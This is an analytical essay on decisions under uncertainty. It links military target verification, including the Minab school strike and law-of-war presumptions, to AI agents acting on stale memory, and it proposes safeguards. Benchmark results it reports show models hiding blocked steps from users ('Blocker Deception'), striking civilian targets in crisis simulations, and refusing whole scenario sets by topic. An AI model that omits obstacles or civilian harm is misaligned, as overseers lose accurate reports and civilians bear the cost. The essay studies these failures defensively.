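*Certify or Refuse* (2026) builds this limit into its procedure. The procedure uses labelled data from the old conditions and unlabelled data from the new ones, and either certifies a policy for answering or refuses to certify one. It assumes that the weights stay below a fixed bound and that a given image means the same thing under both sets of conditions. Decoys would violate the second assumption.

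Collecting new labels avoids some of these assumptions. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a method for decision models built on language models that can use a labelled batch after each change of conditions. The method is meant to keep the error rate among its answers below a set limit, and to update the model only if accuracy improves in the new conditions without falling in the old ones. However, somebody has to determine the correct labels for the new cases after the system has already been working on them.

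The remaining option is for the system to decline some identifications. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises earlier theory showing that no guarantee holds under arbitrary shift in the data unless developers make assumptions about the shift or let the system abstain. Some methods reject single inputs that look unfamiliar, while others can reject a whole batch. When snow first falls during a war, such a system might decline almost everything and leave the work to analysts.

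### Doubt in the law of war

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains a legal version of abstention. In case of doubt, article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian, and article 52(3) requires them to presume that an object normally used by civilians, such as a school, house or place of worship, is not contributing to military action. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't civilian, so they must also try to resolve the doubt. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats the duty to verify as binding customary law.

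Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the presumption of civilian status for objects doesn't cover those not ordinarily dedicated to civilian purposes, such as means of transport. On that reading, the van at Barisha was not presumed civilian, though the men inside it were.

The presumption that the Pentagon added to its *Law of War Manual* in 2023 covers objects as well as people, and no longer applies when the available information indicates a military objective. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, doubts that it changes the evidence a commander needs, although starting from the presumption may affect how officers reason about that evidence. The manual's four considerations are the time and resources available, the risk to civilians of a wrong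 decision, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage. They correspond roughly to the penalties in Chow's rule, but Voss thinks nobody can assign numbers to them in practice.

The revision also added examples of feasible precautions, including increasing surveillance of the target and reassessing approved targets "at reasonable intervals". Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, stressed in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

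### How much doubt triggers the presumption

Almost every identification leaves some doubt, and Voss knows of no scholar who thinks that any doubt should rule out an attack. States that accept the protocol differ on how much doubt should prevent one. Britain applies the presumption only in cases of "substantial doubt". Norway's manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, which comes close to Chow's rule. A group of experts on air warfare avoided the word "presumption" and required reasonable grounds to believe that a normally civilian object "has become and remains" a military objective. Because of the word "remains", evidence of what a building was ten years ago isn't enough.

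Nasu and Watts object that the American wording goes further than the protocol. The protocol's rule applies when there is doubt, whereas the manual seems to make soldiers treat everyone as a civilian until they can show otherwise. They worry that this could cause hesitation in combat and ask whether anyone tested the rule in realistic training. A military lawyer writing for Articles of War makes the more practical complaint that doubt almost always exists in targeting and the manual doesn't state how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

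The complaint is fair, but the older manual had the same gap. A single percentage would probably be wrong for most cases anyway, because the harm caused by waiting varies so much.

A more serious problem is that the protocol's rule applies only when somebody has a doubt. Just Security considers the Minab school clearly covered by the presumption, but a planner who saw only a record listing the building as military may have had no doubt. The legal rule therefore fails when the planner is overconfident, much as Chow's rule fails when a model is. The duty to verify is the better safeguard because it applies however sure the planner feels.

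Two commentators would extend that duty. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele argues that commanders who use AI decision-support systems must also check how reliable the systems are. The manual treats red teams and similar measures against cognitive bias as optional, but Bill Boothby, a retired British air commodore and specialist in targeting law, argues in Articles of War that the legal duty includes them if commanders know that these measures reduce misidentification.

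### Where "cannot tell" can be recorded

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides AI-assisted targeting into three stages: legal qualification (deciding what kinds of people or objects count as targets), classification, and identification and location. Staff can be unsure at any of these stages. The table shows how the American process handles a doubt, step by step.

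| Step | Where staff can record doubt | Who receives it | Whether it stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying | An "unknown" result | The crew or staff conducting the search | Yes, while they keep looking |
| Building the target folder | Notes on sources and confidence | Later reviewers, if they read them | No |
| Vetting | The agencies' statement of confidence | The commander | No, and the commander may skip vetting |
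| Approval | The legal adviser's recommendation | The commander | Only if the commander agrees |
| Strike | A report that the crew can't confirm the target | Whoever controls the engagement | It should, if anyone reports it |
| Assessment | A finding of insufficient evidence | The reviewers | Too late for this target |

Only the search stage has a formal "unknown" category with a prescribed response. After that, a doubt is only a comment attached to a target that continues through the process, and someone with authority has to choose to act on it. The problem is worse if the database's codes for a site's function list only types of facility, with no option for "unknown", because an unsure analyst then has to enter a guess.

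Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, lists questions for the official inquiry, including whether the planners' information raised doubts about the building's status and whether those doubts reached the people who decided on the attack. The analyst's 2019 note suggests that the government may have had information that raised such doubts, but that the planners may not have had it.

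Someone must also have time to resolve a doubt, and such people are harder to find since the cuts to the civilian-harm programme. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that a backlash might lead to a partial restoration, so some of the staff may return.

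### Vetting, no-strike lists and expiry dates

Fixed triggers for vetting would catch some targets that commanders have no doubts about. Vetting could be compulsory, for instance, when nobody has observed a site's use for two years, when all the evidence comes from one source, or when a public map shows a school nearby. Agencies could also vet a small random sample of the other targets to learn how often those are wrong.

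A no-strike list protects only places that someone has already identified. The less complete the list is, the less a site's absence from it should reassure a planner. Suppose 5 percent of the buildings on an old target list have become protected sites. If the no-strike list includes 60 percent of such sites, a building's absence from it lowers the probability that the building is protected from 5 to about 2 percent. If it includes 95 percent, the probability falls to about 0.3 percent. Recently converted buildings are probably the most likely to be missing, so for them the probability falls by less than these figures suggest.

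An expiry date turns an old record back into an "unknown" without anyone having to notice a problem. The model of outdated records gives a way to choose the date. If a share *r* of sites change use each year and a force will accept a probability *ε* that a record is wrong, the record should expire after

*t* = −ln(1 − *ε*) / *r*

years. With *ε* at 1 percent, to match the 99 percent threshold, records last two years if 0.5 percent of sites change use annually, and six months if 2 percent do. The period should run from the last observation of the site's use, not from the last approval.

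Rechecking is a moderate amount of work. A force with 10,000 sites to recheck every six months would make about 55 checks a day. At an hour each, that is a full day's work for seven analysts. With a two-year limit, two analysts would be enough.

American standards already allow such limits. Marta Bo, a researcher on targeting law, writes in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that platforms of this kind can flag the age of data and prompt further verification. She argues that failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The Yeshiva World lists anomaly flagging among the changes made to Maven after the strike, so the earlier functions may have been more limited than Bo suggests. In either case, a flag is only a warning, so an expired record should come off the target list until someone renews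 it.

### The costs of holding back

Declining to identify targets is risky because some of them are real threats. A crew that waits for certainty about an incoming missile may die. Even a fixed site can be urgent, because an air-defence battery left alone on the first day may shoot down aircraft on the second. An enemy who knows that doubt stops attacks can also create doubt deliberately, by putting weapons in schools. The Pentagon's older manual gave this as a reason to reject the presumption.

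The threshold can account for these harms, so they don't justify doing without one. When waiting is dangerous, *H* is high and the required confidence falls. Nasu and Watts quote Boothby's view that an object's dubious character may be enough to justify attacking it in defence against a surprise attack. Boothby notes that the Minab strike, by contrast, came on the first day of the war after a long build-up, when planners had every opportunity to choose targets meticulously. He also thinks Iran appears to have clearly breached its own duty by placing a school beside a base, but that doesn't remove the attacker's duty to verify. Good evidence of weapons in a building overrides the presumption of civilian use.

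Reviewers can also receive more doubtful cases than they can handle. The ten reviewers in the earlier example could fully check 80 of 340 proposed targets a day. If the software abstained on 20 percent, they would receive 68 and could check them all. If it abstained on half, they would receive 170, and 90 would go unchecked. Holding those 90 by default would lose the force time, and letting them go ahead would mean the abstention had no effect on them. *Certify or Refuse* doesn't count a policy that rejects everything as a success, and buyers of targeting software should likewise ask for its coverage as well as its error rate.

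Operators may also learn to override the software. Suppose it abstains on 100 targets and 95 of them turn out to be valid. To the operators, 95 of the checks look like wasted effort. But at Chow's penalties of 1 for each check and 100 for each wrong strike, checking all 100 targets adds up to 100, while overriding every warning adds up to 500 because five strikes are wrong. The operators experience every delay and may never hear about the five errors, so they can wrongly conclude that the checks aren't worth making. A force could counter this by recording each override with a reason, investigating a sample of them and telling the operators what it found. It should also remove warnings that almost never reveal an error, since at these penalties a check is worth making only if more than one warning in a hundred is right.

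## AI agents that act on uncertain perception

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as reading a file, running code or sending a message, and other software carries it out. After each action, the model receives the result and revises its account of the situation. Many agents also write notes for later sessions, so a mistake in one task can affect later ones. Most agents have nothing to do with weapons, but like targeting staff, they act on stored and inferred information about things they can't observe directly. Some of their actions, such as deleting a company's database, are also hard to undo.

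### Updating a belief

An agent sees a log file or a search result and has to infer the rest. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability it assigns to each possible state *s* of its surroundings. After it takes action *a* and observes *o*, its new belief should be

*b*′(*s*′) = *k* × P(*o*|*s*′, *a*) × Σₛ P(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

where *k* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum on the right allows for changes since the last look. The term before it applies Bayes' rule, weighting each state by how well it explains the observation.

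Suppose that last week an agent was 95 percent sure that nobody used a certain database, and that about 1 percent of unused databases come back into use each week. Before looking again, the agent should be about 94 percent sure (0.95 × 0.99). It then sees that nothing has connected to the database in the past hour. An hour without connections is certain if the database is unused and happens half the time if it is in use, so the probability that it is unused rises to about 97 percent.

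Language models don't normally do this arithmetic. Their "beliefs" are mostly sentences in a prompt or a notes file, and the formula is a standard for judging how well the models revise them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats an assistant's memory as a set of beliefs about a person's circumstances, which the assistant can infer only from scattered remarks. The paper draws on work by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) about planning with partial observations.

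### When to look again

Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that the database is unused. Deleting a database that is in use does 1,000 units of harm, and a reliable check counts as a loss of 1 unit. Deleting immediately has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 units, so the agent should check first. Checking is better than deleting immediately unless the agent is at least 99.9 percent sure.

The agent could also leave the database alone. If storing an unused database wastes 10 units, leaving it costs 9.5 on average, which is much better than deleting it unchecked. The value of a check depends on the best option without one:

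value of checking = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss of the best action after the check − cost of the check

In this example, the value of checking is 9.5 − 0 − 1, or 8.5. If the check misses one in ten databases that are in use, deleting a database it reports as unused has an expected loss of 5, and the value of checking falls to 3.5. If it misses two in ten, the expected loss is 10, which is more than the 9.5 from leaving the database alone. The agent should then keep the database whatever the check shows, so the check is worth nothing. Review by someone who sees only the machine's own data is also worth nothing, because it can't improve the decision.

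The calculation also assumes that the agent's confidence is justified. An agent that is wrongly 99.99 percent sure would put the expected loss from deletion at 0.1 and skip the check.

### Old entries in memory

An agent that leaves out the sum in the formula acts as if nothing has changed since its last note. Agents usually search their notes by similarity, which makes this mistake easy. "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" match a question about the cyclist's current team roughly equally well, so the search may return either one.

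*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as athletes' teams and officials' posts. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53 percent of the time. Murshed then had two language models answer questions using the top five results. The table shows the scores of one of them, Qwen2.5 14B.

| What the memory returned | Current fact ranked first | Right answers, no dates | Right answers, years shown |
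|---|---|---|---|
| Entries ranked by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| The same search, re-sorted by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| All versions kept, newest first | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Only the newest version kept | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The last two methods returned the same first entry for every question, so the entries further down the list caused the whole difference in the undated test, which was 65.6 points for Qwen and 29.5 for GLM-4.6. Re-sorting by date lowered Qwen's score by 22.9 points, apparently because of where the newest entry stood in the list. When Murshed reversed the order, re-sorting raised the score by 13.9 points.

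A stronger model might be less sensitive to order. But no model can reliably tell which of two undated statements is newer unless it already has that information or can infer it from their order. Adding the year almost solved the problem and took almost no extra work. However, the dates in this test were correct and showed when each fact was true. If a memory program dates entries by when it last rewrote them, old information will look recent, as an old target record does after a routine approval.

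Murshed also tested working memory systems on 150 of the facts. One of them, Graphiti, marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. That search ranked the current fact first in only 34.7 percent of cases, compared with 83.3 percent when valid entries were placed first. This closely resembles what happened at Minab, where an analyst had noted the changes in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

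Deleting old entries avoids that problem but can also remove unrelated facts. A method called ERASE has a language model decide whether to keep, rewrite or delete the entries closest to each new one. When the smaller model made these decisions, ERASE deleted facts about unrelated people, and the search no longer returned any version of 13.3 percent of the facts. When later entries used a short form of a name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the score for a common method of replacing old entries fell from 85.9 to 51.3 percent. The same problem would arise if two databases listed a building under different names.

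### Early beliefs that survive new evidence

New information often makes an old belief wrong without referring to it. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. If the assistant then suggests a cycle route, it has failed to connect two facts in its records.

Chao and colleagues produced 400 such scenarios and placed the two remarks in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They tested each scenario with a direct question about the old belief, a request that assumed it was still true, and an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right only 15.7 percent of the time.

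The wording of the request made a large difference. When both remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lived, Gemini recognised the change in 92 percent of the direct questions but in only 30 percent of the requests that assumed the old belief. Instructions to "delete the unused database" or prepare strike coordinates for a "military site" similarly assume what the agent ought to check, which is whether the database is unused or the site is military.

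Retrieving the right evidence did not solve the problem. A memory system called LightMem retrieved the new remark for 77.5 percent of the requests with a false assumption, but 99 percent of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The errors began when the new remark arrived. LightMem found the matching old entry 60.5 percent of the time but classified only 3.3 percent of those entries as needing an update. On the Vincennes, too, the correct altitude was available but did not affect the decision. The outcomes are similar, but these tests do not show that a language model fails for the same reasons as a frightened crew.

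Some scenarios require a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions relentless dry heat and a bark scorpion in a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives there, though they might be on holiday. A good agent would become less confident that the user lives in Portland and ask, so some failures on these indirect cases may reflect reasonable caution.

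Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that reviews old entries whenever new information arrives and marks each one as keep, stale, replace or unknown. It raised the score of a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7 to 68 percent. The prototype rejected about three-quarters of the false assumptions but handled fewer than half of the ordinary requests correctly, so rejecting a false assumption evidently isn't enough to produce a good plan.

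### Repeated sources and unreported obstacles

An agent can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that a database is unused, or odds of 4 to 1. It consults a search tool, a dashboard and a documentation assistant, and all three agree, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. If the three sources are independent, the odds rise to 4,000 to 1 and the expected loss from deletion falls to 0.25, too little to justify a check that costs 1. If all three read the same inventory page, the odds are only 40 to 1 and the expected loss is about 24. An agent that wrongly assumed independence would skip a check that it badly needs. The reviewers before the Belgrade bombing made the same mistake with their shared database.

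Sometimes an agent can't complete a step, and the person relying on it never finds out. In two tests reported in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so a model's conduct can improve while its reporting gets worse. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

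OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Whether or not deception is the right word, the omission misleads the reader, because a failed check looks like one that passed. Suppose the agent meets an obstacle in one task in ten. If it mentions 90 percent of the obstacles, about 1 percent of its clean reports omit one. If it mentions only half, about 5 percent do.

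### Questions without an answer

An agent that lacks the evidence for a decision should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that had no definite answer. Some rested on a false premise, some concerned events after the model's training, and others left out an essential fact, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asked how much medicine to give it. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

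Larger models were barely better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining, by 24 percent on average for the two models that the researchers compared with their earlier versions. Abstention worsened even in mathematics, where such training raises accuracy. The models often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

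Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models guess because of how training rewards them. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If a wrong answer instead lost 9 points, guessing would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 90 percent likely to be right. Chow's rule follows the same logic.

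A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models do so, without making them withhold many answers they should have given. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it repairs the underlying weakness. It is still worthwhile for an agent's owner because it takes almost no effort to add.

The models in this study, which include GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025. Much more capable models have replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current model abstains. Evidence from 2026 comes from different tests, but it suggests that newer models still have this weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted most of the false assumptions in Chao and colleagues' requests, and GPT-6.2 left out obstacles.

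### Military scenarios with missing and false information

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as tactical commanders in 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The researchers scored each plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. To imitate poor intelligence, they removed 20 to 80 percent of the sentences, or replaced a similar share of the tactical details with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources.

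The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 with 40 percent of it missing and 0.52 with 60 percent missing. With 40 percent contradictory information, it scored 0.48. False information therefore lowered the score much more than the same amount of missing information, which is a good reason to replace a doubtful label with "unknown" instead of leaving it in place.

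Li and colleagues also read the plans and found that when a lot of information was missing, the models did not reliably become cautious or ask for more. When troop numbers remained but details of terrain and nearby civilians were missing, the models often decided just by comparing troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other.

The scores alone can't show that the models were reckless, because the scoring scheme gives no points for asking a question or declining to decide. A human commander with less information would also plan worse. Three of the tested models, including Claude, were the judges, although the scores they gave correlated strongly with those of human experts on a sample of 27 scenarios.

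Five of the models could reason at length before answering. Doing so raised their scores by 0.02 on average and their compliance with the law of war by 3.8 percentage points, because they more often wrote out the legal limits before choosing an action. The result doesn't contradict AbstentionBench, since these scenarios included all the facts the models needed.

Some models refused to answer, apparently because of the subject rather than the evidence. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model abstains when the evidence is too weak.

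Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied what models choose to attack when they know what the target is. In each of 90 simulated crises, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, including five on plainly civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. At least one country struck such a target in 66.7 percent of the runs with Llama 3.1, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 16.7 percent of those with Gemini 2.5. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns.

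Llama chose 3.47 civilian strikes per run out of about 252 actions, or 1.4 percent, whereas random choices would have produced 42. The menu labelled every target correctly, so these strikes were not identification errors, and an accurate world model would not have prevented them. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, that the simulation left out uncertain information, and that the study had no human baseline.

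Simulations like these can show that a failure is possible and let researchers compare models under identical conditions. They can't show how often that failure would happen in a real headquarters, where the mix of cases, the tools and the human reviewers all differ. Even a model that struck no civilian target in 30 runs could do so in almost 10 percent of runs, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

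### Safeguards for agents

The first safeguard is to attach a date and a source to every belief. A usable memory entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The database "orders-old" is unused |
| Observed | 2 December, 09:00 |
| Evidence | Connection log for the past 90 days, no connections |
| Depends on | The log covers every server |
| Expires | 3 December, 02:00 |

The expiry time follows from the formula for outdated target records. If 1 percent of unused databases come back into use each week and the agent can accept a 0.1 percent risk of a change, the entry expires after about 17 hours. Copies and summaries should keep the original observation time. The "depends on" field lets software find every belief that relies on a source that later proves wrong. *PACMI* (2026) proposes similar tracking and keeps the old entries as history. However, its test of 100 cases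 supplies the links between memories in advance, and a working agent would have to discover them.

The agent should get fresh evidence before an irreversible act, however confident it is. The deletion tool can enforce this by reading the live connection log itself and rejecting the command if it finds recent activity. The tool can also disable the database for 30 days before deleting it, so that the act is reversible during that time. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the database is live, deleting a live database causes a loss of 1,000, an outage causes a loss of 20, and users of a live database notice the outage 95 percent of the time. The expected loss is then 0.05 × (20 + 0.05 × 1,000), or 3.5, compared with 50 for immediate deletion. The delay has to be longer than the normal gaps in use, because accountants who open a database once a quarter may not notice a 30-day outage.

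An independent check needs a different source. Comparing the inventory page with the connection log can expose an error in either, while having a second language model read the same notes adds little. If the second check involves judgment, whoever does it should not see the first answer.

The agent also needs a formal "cannot tell" output, alongside "in use" and "unused". When the agent returns "cannot tell", the software that runs it should halt the deletion and every later step that depends on it, and tell a named person what is missing and what would settle the question. If nobody replies, the task stays halted. Conflicting evidence should trigger the same halt and notice, since the models in WARBENCH tended to pick one report and carry on.

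The software should log what the agent believed, its evidence, its action and the outcome. The log should take the status of each required step from the tools' error messages, so that a missing file is recorded even if the model's summary omits it. Reviewers should later investigate a random sample of actions, including those that drew no complaint, to find out whether claims made with 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time.

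Direct evidence supports only some of these measures. Murshed's experiment supports including dates, and Chao and colleagues' prototype supports an "unknown" mark. With instructions, models less often failed to abstain or to report obstacles. Support for independent checks and sampled outcomes comes from the arithmetic and the military cases. Instructions don't prevent every failure, so the most important stops belong in the software around the model.

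### How far the comparison with targeting goes

An old entry, a repeated source or an uncalibrated probability misleads an AI agent in the same way as a targeting officer, because Bayes' rule is the same for both. But the agent can often check and correct its mistakes more easily. A reviewer may need an hour and a new satellite image to find out what a building is for, while an agent can often query a live system in under a second. An agent can also restore a file from a backup and often learn within minutes whether its change worked, whereas armed forces may never learn whom they hit.

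An agent that can undo most of its errors shouldn't treat every step as cautiously as a military strike. Suppose a task has 200 steps, each with a 5 percent chance of error. Count each check as a loss of 1 unit, an error in any of the 195 reversible steps as a loss of 2, and an error in any of the five irreversible steps as a loss of 1,000. Checking every step loses 200 units. Checking only the irreversible steps loses 5, plus an expected 19.5 from errors in the rest. Requiring a check at every step would make the agent much less useful and might lead its owner to switch the checks off.

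Other differences make agents more dangerous. A thousand copies of an agent that share one false memory entry can repeat the same mistake before anyone reviews the first one. Emails, payments and published secrets are also hard to take back, even when checking beforehand would have taken little effort.

An agent's advantages shrink further in military work. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language-model agents to draft operational plans and test courses of action under human oversight. Such an agent can produce another plan in seconds, but checking whether a building is still a barracks takes longer, and nobody can undo a strike on it.
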